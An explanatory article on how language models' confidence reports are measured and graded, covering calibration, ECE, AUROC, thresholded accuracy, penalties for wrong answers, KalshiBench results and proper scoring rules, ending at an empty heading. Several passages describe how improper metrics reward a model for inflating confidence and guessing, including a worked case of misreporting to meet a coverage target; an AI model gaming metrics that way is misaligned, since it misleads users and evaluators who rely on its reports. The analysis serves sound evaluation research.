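# What accuracy metrics hide when grading language models' confidence reports

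## What is a confidence report, and what can it be checked against?

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Its answers read equally fluently whether they are right or wrong, so people who depend on them often also want a confidence report, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the answer is right. A system with good confidence reports can pass doubtful questions to a stronger model, ask a person to review them, or decline to answer (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *ConfidenceBench*, 2026).

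A confidence report is harder to grade than an answer because a report of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, however the answer turns out. The choice of measure matters because developers use scores to train and select models, and some measures give a false report a better score than an honest one.

### Where the number comes from

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) of OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One of its questions is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose a model gives that answer. There are three common ways to attach a confidence to it. The model's numbers below are invented.

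Stated confidence is a number that the model writes out. For example, the prompt asks for a best guess and a percentage, and the model replies with "Michio Sugeno" and "80%". Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to do this in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They called it "verbalized probability", and "verbalized confidence" is still a common name for it. The method adds a few tokens and works with any model that writes text. But the model generates the "80%" as text too, and nothing forces it to agree with the probabilities from which the model picked the name.

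Answer probability is calculated from the token probabilities. If the model gave "Michio" 0.60 and then "Sugeno" 0.95, the whole answer had a probability of 0.57. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is about 0.75. Wording is a worse problem. "Sugeno" and "It was Michio Sugeno" make the same claim but split the probability between them, which is why Lin and colleagues objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty about phrasing as well as about facts. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by printing lettered options. Its sample question asks for the first president of the United States and offers Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, so all the probability for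 Washington goes to the letter B. Many commercial models do not give outsiders access to token probabilities.

Sampled confidence doesn't require such access, but it does require asking the same question many times. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times and measured how often the most frequent answer appeared. If 64 of the 100 replies name Sugeno, the sampled confidence is 0.64. This method needs a rule for deciding which replies agree. Wei and colleagues matched strings of text, whereas Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, mostly had a second language model merge replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Fewer than 100 repetitions may be enough. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used ten in *Just Ask for Calibration*, and saw no meaningful gain in calibration when they tried twenty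 on one model.

The same answer has therefore received scores of 0.80, 0.57 and 0.64. In real measurements, the gaps can be much wider. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probability on the same answers, and the stated figure averages 25 to 60 percentage points higher. Answer probability also changes with the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for an answer and a confidence. A figure for "the model's confidence" therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was measured.

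### One answer, one outcome

However the report was produced, the grader can usually check it only against whether the answer was right (1) or wrong (0). An honest report matches the chance of being right given what the model has to go on. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) describes the goal similarly, as the probability of being correct conditional on the model's own limitations. A single outcome can't confirm or refute such a number, because a right answer is compatible with a report of 0.99 or 0.3.

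Evaluators can check whether a model's confidence reports are honest only over many answers, because, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes, each input typically has only one observed outcome. They group answers with similar confidence and compare the average report with the share that were right. Chance still makes this comparison imprecise. If a model reports 0.6 on fifty answers, and each has a 0.6 chance of being right, the expected number of right answers is 30, but about 97 in every 100 such batches would have between 23 and 37. A count of 35 would therefore not rule out 0.6, even though it is the expected count for a report of 0.7.

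One could also ask the model the same question repeatedly and record how often it succeeds. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this success rate is the better target for some purposes, such as deciding how much computing time to give a question. But a reader who has only one answer wants to know whether that answer is correct, which is a different quantity. Among questions where one sampled answer had been wrong, they found that the model's success rate over repeated attempts ranged from 0 to 1.

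A confidence report can very occasionally be checked against the true probability. Michael and colleagues built a test, LifeEval, in which a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and reports the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability, so even a single report can be compared with a correct value, which isn't possible for trivia questions.

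The recorded outcome can also be wrong. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty because the question is ambiguous or its sources contradict each other, so a model can lose credit for a good answer. Graders also have to decide how to score refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, whose questions have four options, treat a refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse most often on hard questions.

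### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated when answers given with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p that the model reports.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Calibration is a property of a set of answers rather than a single report, and it depends on which questions are in the set. For example, the models that Michael and colleagues tested were mostly underconfident on school science questions and overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam.

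A reliability diagram plots the same definition, with confidence on the horizontal axis, the share of right answers on the vertical axis, and one point for each group of answers. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, meaning the model is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it show underconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the plot does not show how many answers are in each group, so a point far below the diagonal may represent only a few answers.

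Overconfidence across a set of answers is average confidence minus accuracy. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, so they were overconfident by nine points. But on the hardest LifeEval questions, where the guess had to fall within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability of being right was 9.6%, while on easier ones the models tended to be underconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a model whose confidence is 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half has an overconfidence of zero.

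Expected calibration error, or ECE, prevents this cancellation between groups by taking the size of each gap before averaging. The evaluator sorts n answers into M bins by their confidence and computes

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, accₘ is the share that were right, and confₘ is their average confidence. The best possible ECE is zero. On LifeEval, the average ECE was 0.037 for the five models that their makers sell as reasoning models (trained to work through a problem before answering) and 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models.

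The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Researchers compute it in several ways. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers in each. The result can depend on this choice, and ECE has other flaws.

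### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibrated confidence reports may still be of little use. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) gives the extreme case of a method that attaches the model's overall accuracy to every answer. This method is perfectly calibrated but barely informative, because identical scores can't show which answers need checking.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and one wrong answer with confidence 0.6. Pairing each right answer with the wrong one gives a score of 1 for the 0.9 answer and ½ for the tie, so the AUROC is the average,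 0.75. Random confidence values would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the reports. Dividing every report by ten would ruin a calibrated model's calibration but leave its AUROC unchanged. When Kim and Kang changed the text in front of the fixed answers, the average AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Rescaling the scores could not have caused that rise, so the new text had changed how the answers ranked by probability.

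### How developers train the models

Confidence also depends on a model's training. Developers usually work through some or all of these stages:

- In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and the penalty at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came. The product is a base model.
- Supervised fine-tuning keeps that penalty but switches to a smaller collection of example requests with good replies.
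- Preference tuning works from comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, then reward the language model for replies that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.
- Correctness-only training, also known as RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, typically in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result.

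In their basic forms, preference tuning and correctness-only training do not reward accurate probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many models were poorly calibrated after this general kind of post-training.

### Four reporters, one set of answers

We can compare measures on equal terms using an invented example. A model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It gets 45 of the easy questions and 30 of the hard ones right, so its accuracy is 75%. The model can distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but within each group it cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. Four reporters each assign confidence to these same 100 answers.

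| Reporter | Confidence on each easy answer (45 of 50 right) | Confidence on each hard answer (30 of 50 right) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Always-certain | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Base-rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Inflated | 0.99 | 0.85 |

The honest reporter uses all the information the model has about its chances of being right and adds nothing. The base-rate reporter is the constant method that Yang, Tsai and Yamada described, which ignores the difference between easy and hard questions. The inflated reporter keeps that difference but raises its confidence on both. The always-certain reporter exaggerates a real pattern. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) describes models from several families consistently giving high confidence to wrong answers.

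When the model gets a hard question right, a confidence report of 0.99 is closer to the outcome than the calibrated 0.60. The overconfidence is visible only across the other hard questions, 20 of which the model got wrong.

The inflated reporter's ECE takes three steps. With ten bins of equal width, its two confidence values fall into separate bins of fifty answers each. In the easy bin, confidence is 0.99 and accuracy is 45/50 = 0.90, a gap of 0.09. In the hard bin, confidence is 0.85 and accuracy is 30/50 = 0.60, a gap of 0.25. Each bin holds half the answers, so

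ECE = 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.045 + 0.125 = 0.17.

Both gaps are in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and the inflated reporter's overconfidence is also 0.17 (an average confidence of 0.92 minus an accuracy of 0.75).

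## What does accuracy at a threshold fail to see?

The four reporters gave the same 100 answers, so a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that records only right and wrong gives each of them 75%. Evaluators who want to use the confidence reports often check only whether each one is above a cut-off t, such as 0.8. Any score that uses only the result of that check is a form of thresholded accuracy. It is easy to compute and resembles how people use confidence, since someone deciding whether to act on an answer must eventually accept or reject it. But with a cut-off of 0.8, it treats 0.81 and 0.99 as the same report, and one common version gives the honest reporter a lower score than the overconfident ones.

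### Four ways to count

"Accuracy" can refer to any of these calculations:

- Plain answer accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It ignores confidence.
- Agreement counts a success when an answer is right and its confidence is above t, or when it is wrong and its confidence is below t.
- Accuracy with coverage starts by dropping every answer whose confidence is below t. The evaluator then reports the share of answers kept (coverage) and the share of those that are right.
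- Penalized points give 1 for a right answer above t, take away t/(1−t) for a wrong one, and give 0 for anything below t, which counts as abstaining, or replying "I don't know".

At t = 0.5 none of these separates the reporters, because all their confidence values are above 0.5. Each has 75% agreement, 100% coverage and 50 points (75 right answers minus 25 wrong ones, at a penalty of 1). At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, and the results differ:

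| Reporter | Plain accuracy | Agreement | Coverage | Accuracy of kept answers | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 75% | 65% | 50% | 90% | +25 |
| Always-certain | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% | −25 |
| Base-rate | 75% | 25% | 0% | none kept | 0 |
| Inflated | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% | −25 |

The two overconfident reporters score higher on agreement than the honest one. The honest reporter gives the hard answers 0.60, which is below the cut-off, so the 30 that turn out right all count against it. In general, if an answer has probability q of being right, a report above the cut-off t agrees with the outcome with probability q, and a report below t agrees with probability 1 − q. Reporting above t therefore gives a better expected score whenever q is more than one half, whatever t is. A model graded by agreement at 0.8 does best by reporting more than 0.8 on every answer that is more likely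 right than wrong.

Agreement is misleading in the same way when a second language model judges whether answers are right. A judge that accepts every answer agrees with the truth as often as the answers are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 80.5% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Accepting all its answers would therefore give about 81% agreement, and Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, reached 84%. By the paper's idealized calculation, measuring that judge's error rates well enough to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy would take about four times as many human labels as checking a random sample of the answers directly. When GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was only slightly higher, at 89%, but using the judge would take about 30% fewer labels than checking directly.

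Reporting coverage alongside accuracy is more informative. It shows that the honest reporter keeps half its answers and that 90% of those are right. But ranking models requires combining the two numbers, and obvious ways of doing so encourage misreporting. Ranking by accuracy alone favors a model that keeps only its few safest answers. A more reasonable goal is the highest coverage at which at least 80% of the kept answers are right. Yet a model with the honest reporter's knowledge could raise its coverage from 50% to 75% by reporting 0.85 on 25 randomly chosen hard answers. On average, 45 + 15 = 60 of its 75 kept answers would be right, which is exactly 80%. It would meet the target even though those 25 reports are each 25 points too high, because its easy answers are right more than 80% of the time.

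Evaluators often choose the cut-off that gives each method its best result. This hides even more, because a method whose numbers are all far too low gets a lower cut-off. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested how well confidence picks out the wrong parts of machine translations. For the model Aya23, two methods tied with an average F1 of 0.13, compared with 0.04 for random labels. (F1 combines the share of real errors that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are real errors.) One method used the spread of the model's token probabilities, and the other asked the model for a number for each word. The first had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06, and the second had an ECE of 0.26.

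### Why the penalty is t/(1−t)

Suppose an answer has a chance q of being right and a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L,

and the score for abstaining is 0. We want the two to be equal when q = t, which requires t = (1 − t)L, so L = t/(1−t). With that penalty, the expected score for answering becomes

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, answering is worthwhile exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75, 4 at 0.8 and 9 at 0.9.

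At t = 0.8, answering an easy question scores (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = +0.5 points on average, and answering a hard one scores (0.6 − 0.8)/0.2 = −1. The honest reporter answers only the 50 easy questions and scores 25 points. The always-certain and inflated reporters also answer the hard ones, lose 50 points, and finish at −25. The base-rate reporter abstains on everything, so it misses the 25 points available on the easy questions.

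Other ways of assigning points create the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, also consider giving 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for an error, which stops the penalty from growing without limit as t approaches 1. These versions only shift or rescale the points, so they don't change whether answering or abstaining is the better choice. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the rule itself to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should abstain.

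With this penalty, no other way of reporting can score higher on average than honest reporting, given the same knowledge. But many can equal it, because all reports on the same side of t earn the same score. A model that reported 0.99 on the easy answers and 0 on the hard ones would also earn 25 points at t = 0.8, although the 0 is badly wrong.

A different threshold exposes different errors. At t = 0.95 the penalty is 19. The honest and base-rate reporters abstain throughout and score 0, the inflated reporter answers only the easy questions and scores −50, and the always-certain reporter scores −400. The last two had tied at 0.8. (Averaging over many thresholds leads to proper scoring rules, which reward the honest number itself.)

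### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Many benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers, which is equivalent to setting t to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently produce falsehoods, after developers have worked to prevent it. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01 points. However little a model knows about the answer, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers use these scores to choose models, data and training methods, so the incentive to guess affects the models that people use.

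The 2026 version of the argument, published in *Nature*, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, despite making almost four times as many errors. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When told to answer every question, GPT-5-mini gained about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions, raising its accuracy to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. This suggests that it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

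Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, a reply that admits ignorance might earn only 3 or 4 points because it is unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors could earn 5 or 6.

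Better models will not remove the incentive to guess, because, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, explains, some real-world questions are unanswerable, so accuracy will never reach 100%. Kalai and colleagues do not expect additional hallucination tests to help much, because the main leaderboards would still reward guessing. They want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold in the prompt instead. In the 2025 wording, the prompt instructs the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and lists the points for right answers, errors and "I don't know".

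Some human exams, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT, have taken marks off for wrong answers and said so in the instructions. Stating the threshold matters because a hidden penalty leaves developers to argue over the right balance between caution and helpfulness. If the threshold is in the prompt, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence as a number.

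They tested the proposal's effect on incentives with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a simple method for reducing hallucinations, each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered all four models' accuracy, Gemini's from 71% to 61%, so a developer watching accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the method raised all four scores, Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models without the method scored below the zero they would have received for never answering.

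Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real requests, so ordinary benchmarks are more realistic in that respect. Scoring replies as right, wrong or abstaining also does not record hedges such as "I would guess".

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

The proposal rewards a model for comparing its chance of being right with the threshold t in the prompt, but a rise in abstention does not show that the model makes this comparison. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at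 all to the threshold. Without the line, the same increase in t actually reduced abstention by 5.5 points.

To rule out the possibility that these models could not estimate their own chances of being correct, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, supplied a probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain under the stated rule. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average was 0.037. So the models mostly failed to apply the threshold even when they were given the probability.

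Larger models respond more to stated thresholds. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often at higher thresholds, although not often enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a test of eleven frontier models with penalties of up to 100 points stated in the prompt. According to Moon's summary, the penalties changed abstention only partly. The prompt's wording still matters for some fairly large models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o led Gemma 3 27B to abstain on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them the model abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

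Training can improve the response, though earlier attempts failed. One failed, according to He and colleagues, because of a standard step in reinforcement learning. The algorithm generates several replies to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only right and wrong answers, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect on the model as a penalty of 1. After removing the division and gradually reducing the largest penalties during training, He and colleagues found that raising the stated target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49% and the accuracy of the answers it gave from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about nine points too low.

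Alternatively, the evaluator can ask for a confidence report and apply the threshold outside the model. Coverage then cannot rise as t rises, because any answer that passes a high threshold also passes a lower one. But the reported confidence has to be accurate near the threshold. Moon fitted an adjustment to the models' confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set. At t = 0.75, the result was worse than giving the models the option to answer "I abstain".

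### KalshiBench: similar accuracy, different confidence

On a yes-or-no question, a model that predicts "yes" whenever it puts the chance above one half gets the same accuracy whether it reports 51% or 99%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade on future events. Five models from late 2025 each answered 300 questions that closed after October 1, 2025, so that the outcomes would not be in their training data. The table gives accuracy, average confidence, and the percentage of answers with confidence above 90% that were wrong.

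| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap (points) | Wrong when above 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |

The accuracies lie within five points of each other, and with 300 questions chance alone could account for much of that. They are also not far above the 60% that a model would get by always answering "no". The confidence gaps vary much more, from 4.5 to 16 points. DeepSeek has the lowest accuracy of the five, but its answers above 90% confidence were wrong less than half as often as Qwen3's. (DeepSeek gave at most 49 such answers, so that comparison is rough.)

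Nel's best-known figures show an even wider spread, with ECE running from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but they are unreliable. The prompt asked for the probability that the outcome would be "yes", and Nel calculated ECE as if every number meant that. But GPT-5.2 gave a number of 50 or higher on 299 of the 300 questions while answering "yes" on only 69. It had evidently reported confidence in its own answer, so the calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes". The column labeled accuracy in Nel's reliability data is the share of questions that resolved "yes". For GPT-5.2, that share corresponds to 121 questions, although the model got 196 right. The mix-up seems to partly affect three of the other models, and it undermines Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning made GPT-5.2 the worst calibrated of the five.

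The average confidences in the table avoid this problem because they match a calculation that counts both 5% and 95% as 95% confidence in the favored answer. This calculation works under either reading of the prompt.

### The case for reporting calibration

Results like these support publishing a calibration score next to accuracy, which is a simpler reform than changing the points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that two models that are both right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them signals which answers are doubtful. They reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave calibration. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report did show calibration, both before and after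 fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense meant their review as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

Reporting calibration would often take little extra work. A calibration score needs only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgment for each answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most current benchmarks can already supply both. They want leaderboards to add a column for the score and reviewers to treat its absence as a gap in a paper's method. They make the same case for research that uses confidence internally, for example to choose which examples a model should train on. They consider their proposal compatible with penalties for wrong answers, which test whether a model declines the right questions at one level of risk. A calibration score tests the confidence numbers that a user would need to choose a different level.

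Calibration error would have to be reported alongside accuracy rather than replace it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every question wrongly and reports 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero, but few people would want its answers. Calibration error is also harder to measure for long, open-ended replies, where part of an answer can be right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense see no settled definition of correctness or confidence for such replies.

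## Why do proper scoring rules reward an honest number?

With a penalty of t/(1−t), an honest report earns the best expected score at a cut-off of t, but so does every other report on the same side of the cut-off. Statisticians call a score strictly proper when the honest number is the only report that earns the best expected score. Such a score has to depend on the number itself, not just on which side of a cut-off it falls. Much of the theory grew out of weather forecasting, where people have long graded statements such as "70% chance of rain". *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) presents the theory in general form.

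A scoring rule turns a confidence report and an outcome into a number. Suppose that lower numbers are better. Let p be the answer's chance of being right, given what the model has to go on, and let q be the confidence that the model reports. The expected loss is

L(q, p) = p × (loss if right) + (1 − p) × (loss if wrong),

where both losses depend on q. The rule is proper if L(p, p) ≤ L(q, p) for every p and q, so that no report does better on average than the honest one. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when q = p, so that every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery credit the term to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy and trace the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952.

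By this definition, plain answer accuracy is trivially proper, because the confidence report doesn't affect it. Penalized points are proper but not strictly proper. Agreement at a cut-off of 0.8 is improper, because a model can raise its expected score by reporting more than 0.8 for an answer that has a 0.6 chance of being right.

A score can use the exact reported number and still not be proper. For example, scoring the absolute difference between the report q and the outcome gives an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, where p is the probability that the answer is right. For one of the hard answers in the four-reporter example, where p is 0.6, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.48, while reporting 1 lowers it to 0.40. Under this score, reporting 1 gives the lowest expected loss whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong.

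### The Brier score

The Brier score squares the difference instead. A right answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs q², so the expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The model's report doesn't affect the first term, p(1 − p). The second term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The second term is also the exact amount that misreporting adds to the expected loss. On a hard answer, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.24, and the inflated reporter's 0.85 adds 0.25² = 0.0625.

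Squaring works because the loss grows faster as the error gets larger. Suppose a model raises its report q slightly. If the answer is right, the loss falls at a rate of 2(1 − q), and if it is wrong, the loss rises at a rate of 2q. Weighted by p and 1 − p, the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer, these rates balance only at q = p. With the absolute difference, both rates are 1 for any report, so if raising the report a little lowers the expected loss, raising it to 1 lowers the expected loss the most.

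### The log score

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A right answer costs −ln q and a wrong one costs −ln(1 − q). The expected loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

and its slope as q changes is

−p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (q − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any report between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The loss is therefore lowest only at q = p, which makes the log score strictly proper too.

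The corresponding slope for the Brier score is 2(q − p). Both slopes contain the factor q − p, which makes the honest report best. The Brier score always multiplies this factor by 2, while the log score multiplies it by 1/(q(1 − q)), which grows without limit as the report approaches 0 or 1. Under the log score, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 if it was reported at 0.99, 9.2 at 0.9999, and infinite at exactly 1.

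The table applies both rules to the four reporters' 100 answers. It uses natural logarithms, and lower is better in both columns.

| Reporter | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| Base-rate | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Inflated | 0.200 | 0.663 |
| Always-certain | 0.245 | 1.159 |

The honest reporter ranks first on both scores, though it ranked behind the two overconfident reporters on agreement at 0.8. The base-rate reporter moves from last on agreement to second. It beats the inflated reporter, even though the inflated reporter can tell easy questions from hard ones, because here exaggeration hurts the inflated reporter's score more than that ability helps it. Almost all of the always-certain reporter's log score comes from its 25 wrong answers.

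A proper rule gives the honest report the best expected score, but a dishonest report can score better on a single answer. If a hard answer turns out right, a report of 0.99 has a Brier loss of 0.0001, while the honest 0.60 has a loss of 0.16. Because the honest report has the better expected score on each answer, it also has the better expected total over any number of answers. Some common adjustments to proper rules remove this guarantee. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which rescale a forecaster's average score so that a reference forecast gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, are generally improper even when they start from a proper rule. For the Brier version, the gain from misreporting shrinks toward zero as the number of forecasts grows.

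Infinitely many other rules are strictly proper, and they can be constructed from a graph with p on the horizontal axis and expected loss on the vertical axis. For a fixed report, the expected loss is a straight line in p. A Brier report of 0.9, for example, gives the line 0.81 − 0.8p. Honest reporting gives the curve p(1 − p), and the line touches this curve at p = 0.9 and lies above it everywhere else. Gneiting and Raftery prove that every well-behaved proper rule has this form. Any curve that bends downward throughout gives a strictly proper rule, with the losses read off the lines that touch it.

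### A proper score is an average over cut-offs

Proper scores are averages of threshold tests, in which a user accepts an answer if its reported confidence is above a threshold t and rejects it otherwise. The penalty is t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is (1 − p)t for accepting and p(1 − t) for rejecting, so accepting has the lower expected penalty exactly when p is greater than t.

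At t = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.2 for rejecting a right one. The average penalty is 0.10 for the honest reporter, 0.15 for the base-rate reporter, and 0.20 for each of the two overconfident reporters. Agreement at 0.8 failed because it penalized both mistakes equally, which suits only a cut-off of one half.

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that any proper score can be built from these costs, provided that it charges nothing for a report of 1 on a right answer or 0 on a wrong one. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, state the result as

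loss = ∫₀¹ (cost at cut-off t) × w(t) dt,

where the weight w(t) is never negative. The score is strictly proper if and only if the weight is positive at almost every cut-off. That condition explains why a single threshold can't single out the honest number. A false report is harmful only to users whose cut-offs lie between it and the truth, so the average has to include some users in every such gap.

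Suppose every cut-off has the same weight, w(t) = 1. A right answer with report q causes a loss only for users with cut-offs above q, who reject it, and the total loss is ∫ (1 − t) dt from q to 1, or (1 − q)²/2. A wrong answer causes a loss only for users with cut-offs below q, who accept it, and the total loss is ∫ t dt from 0 to q, or q²/2. These totals are half the Brier losses, and halving changes no ranking.

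With the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the same steps give −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. This weight is about 25 times as large at a cut-off of 0.99 as at 0.5. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out that the log score therefore gives extra importance to decisions in which one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

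Their survey suggests that researchers seldom use either rule to evaluate classifiers. They had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, two on machine learning and its applications to health and one on fairness and accountability. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score, and fewer than 5% used the log score.

### From penalized points to the Brier score

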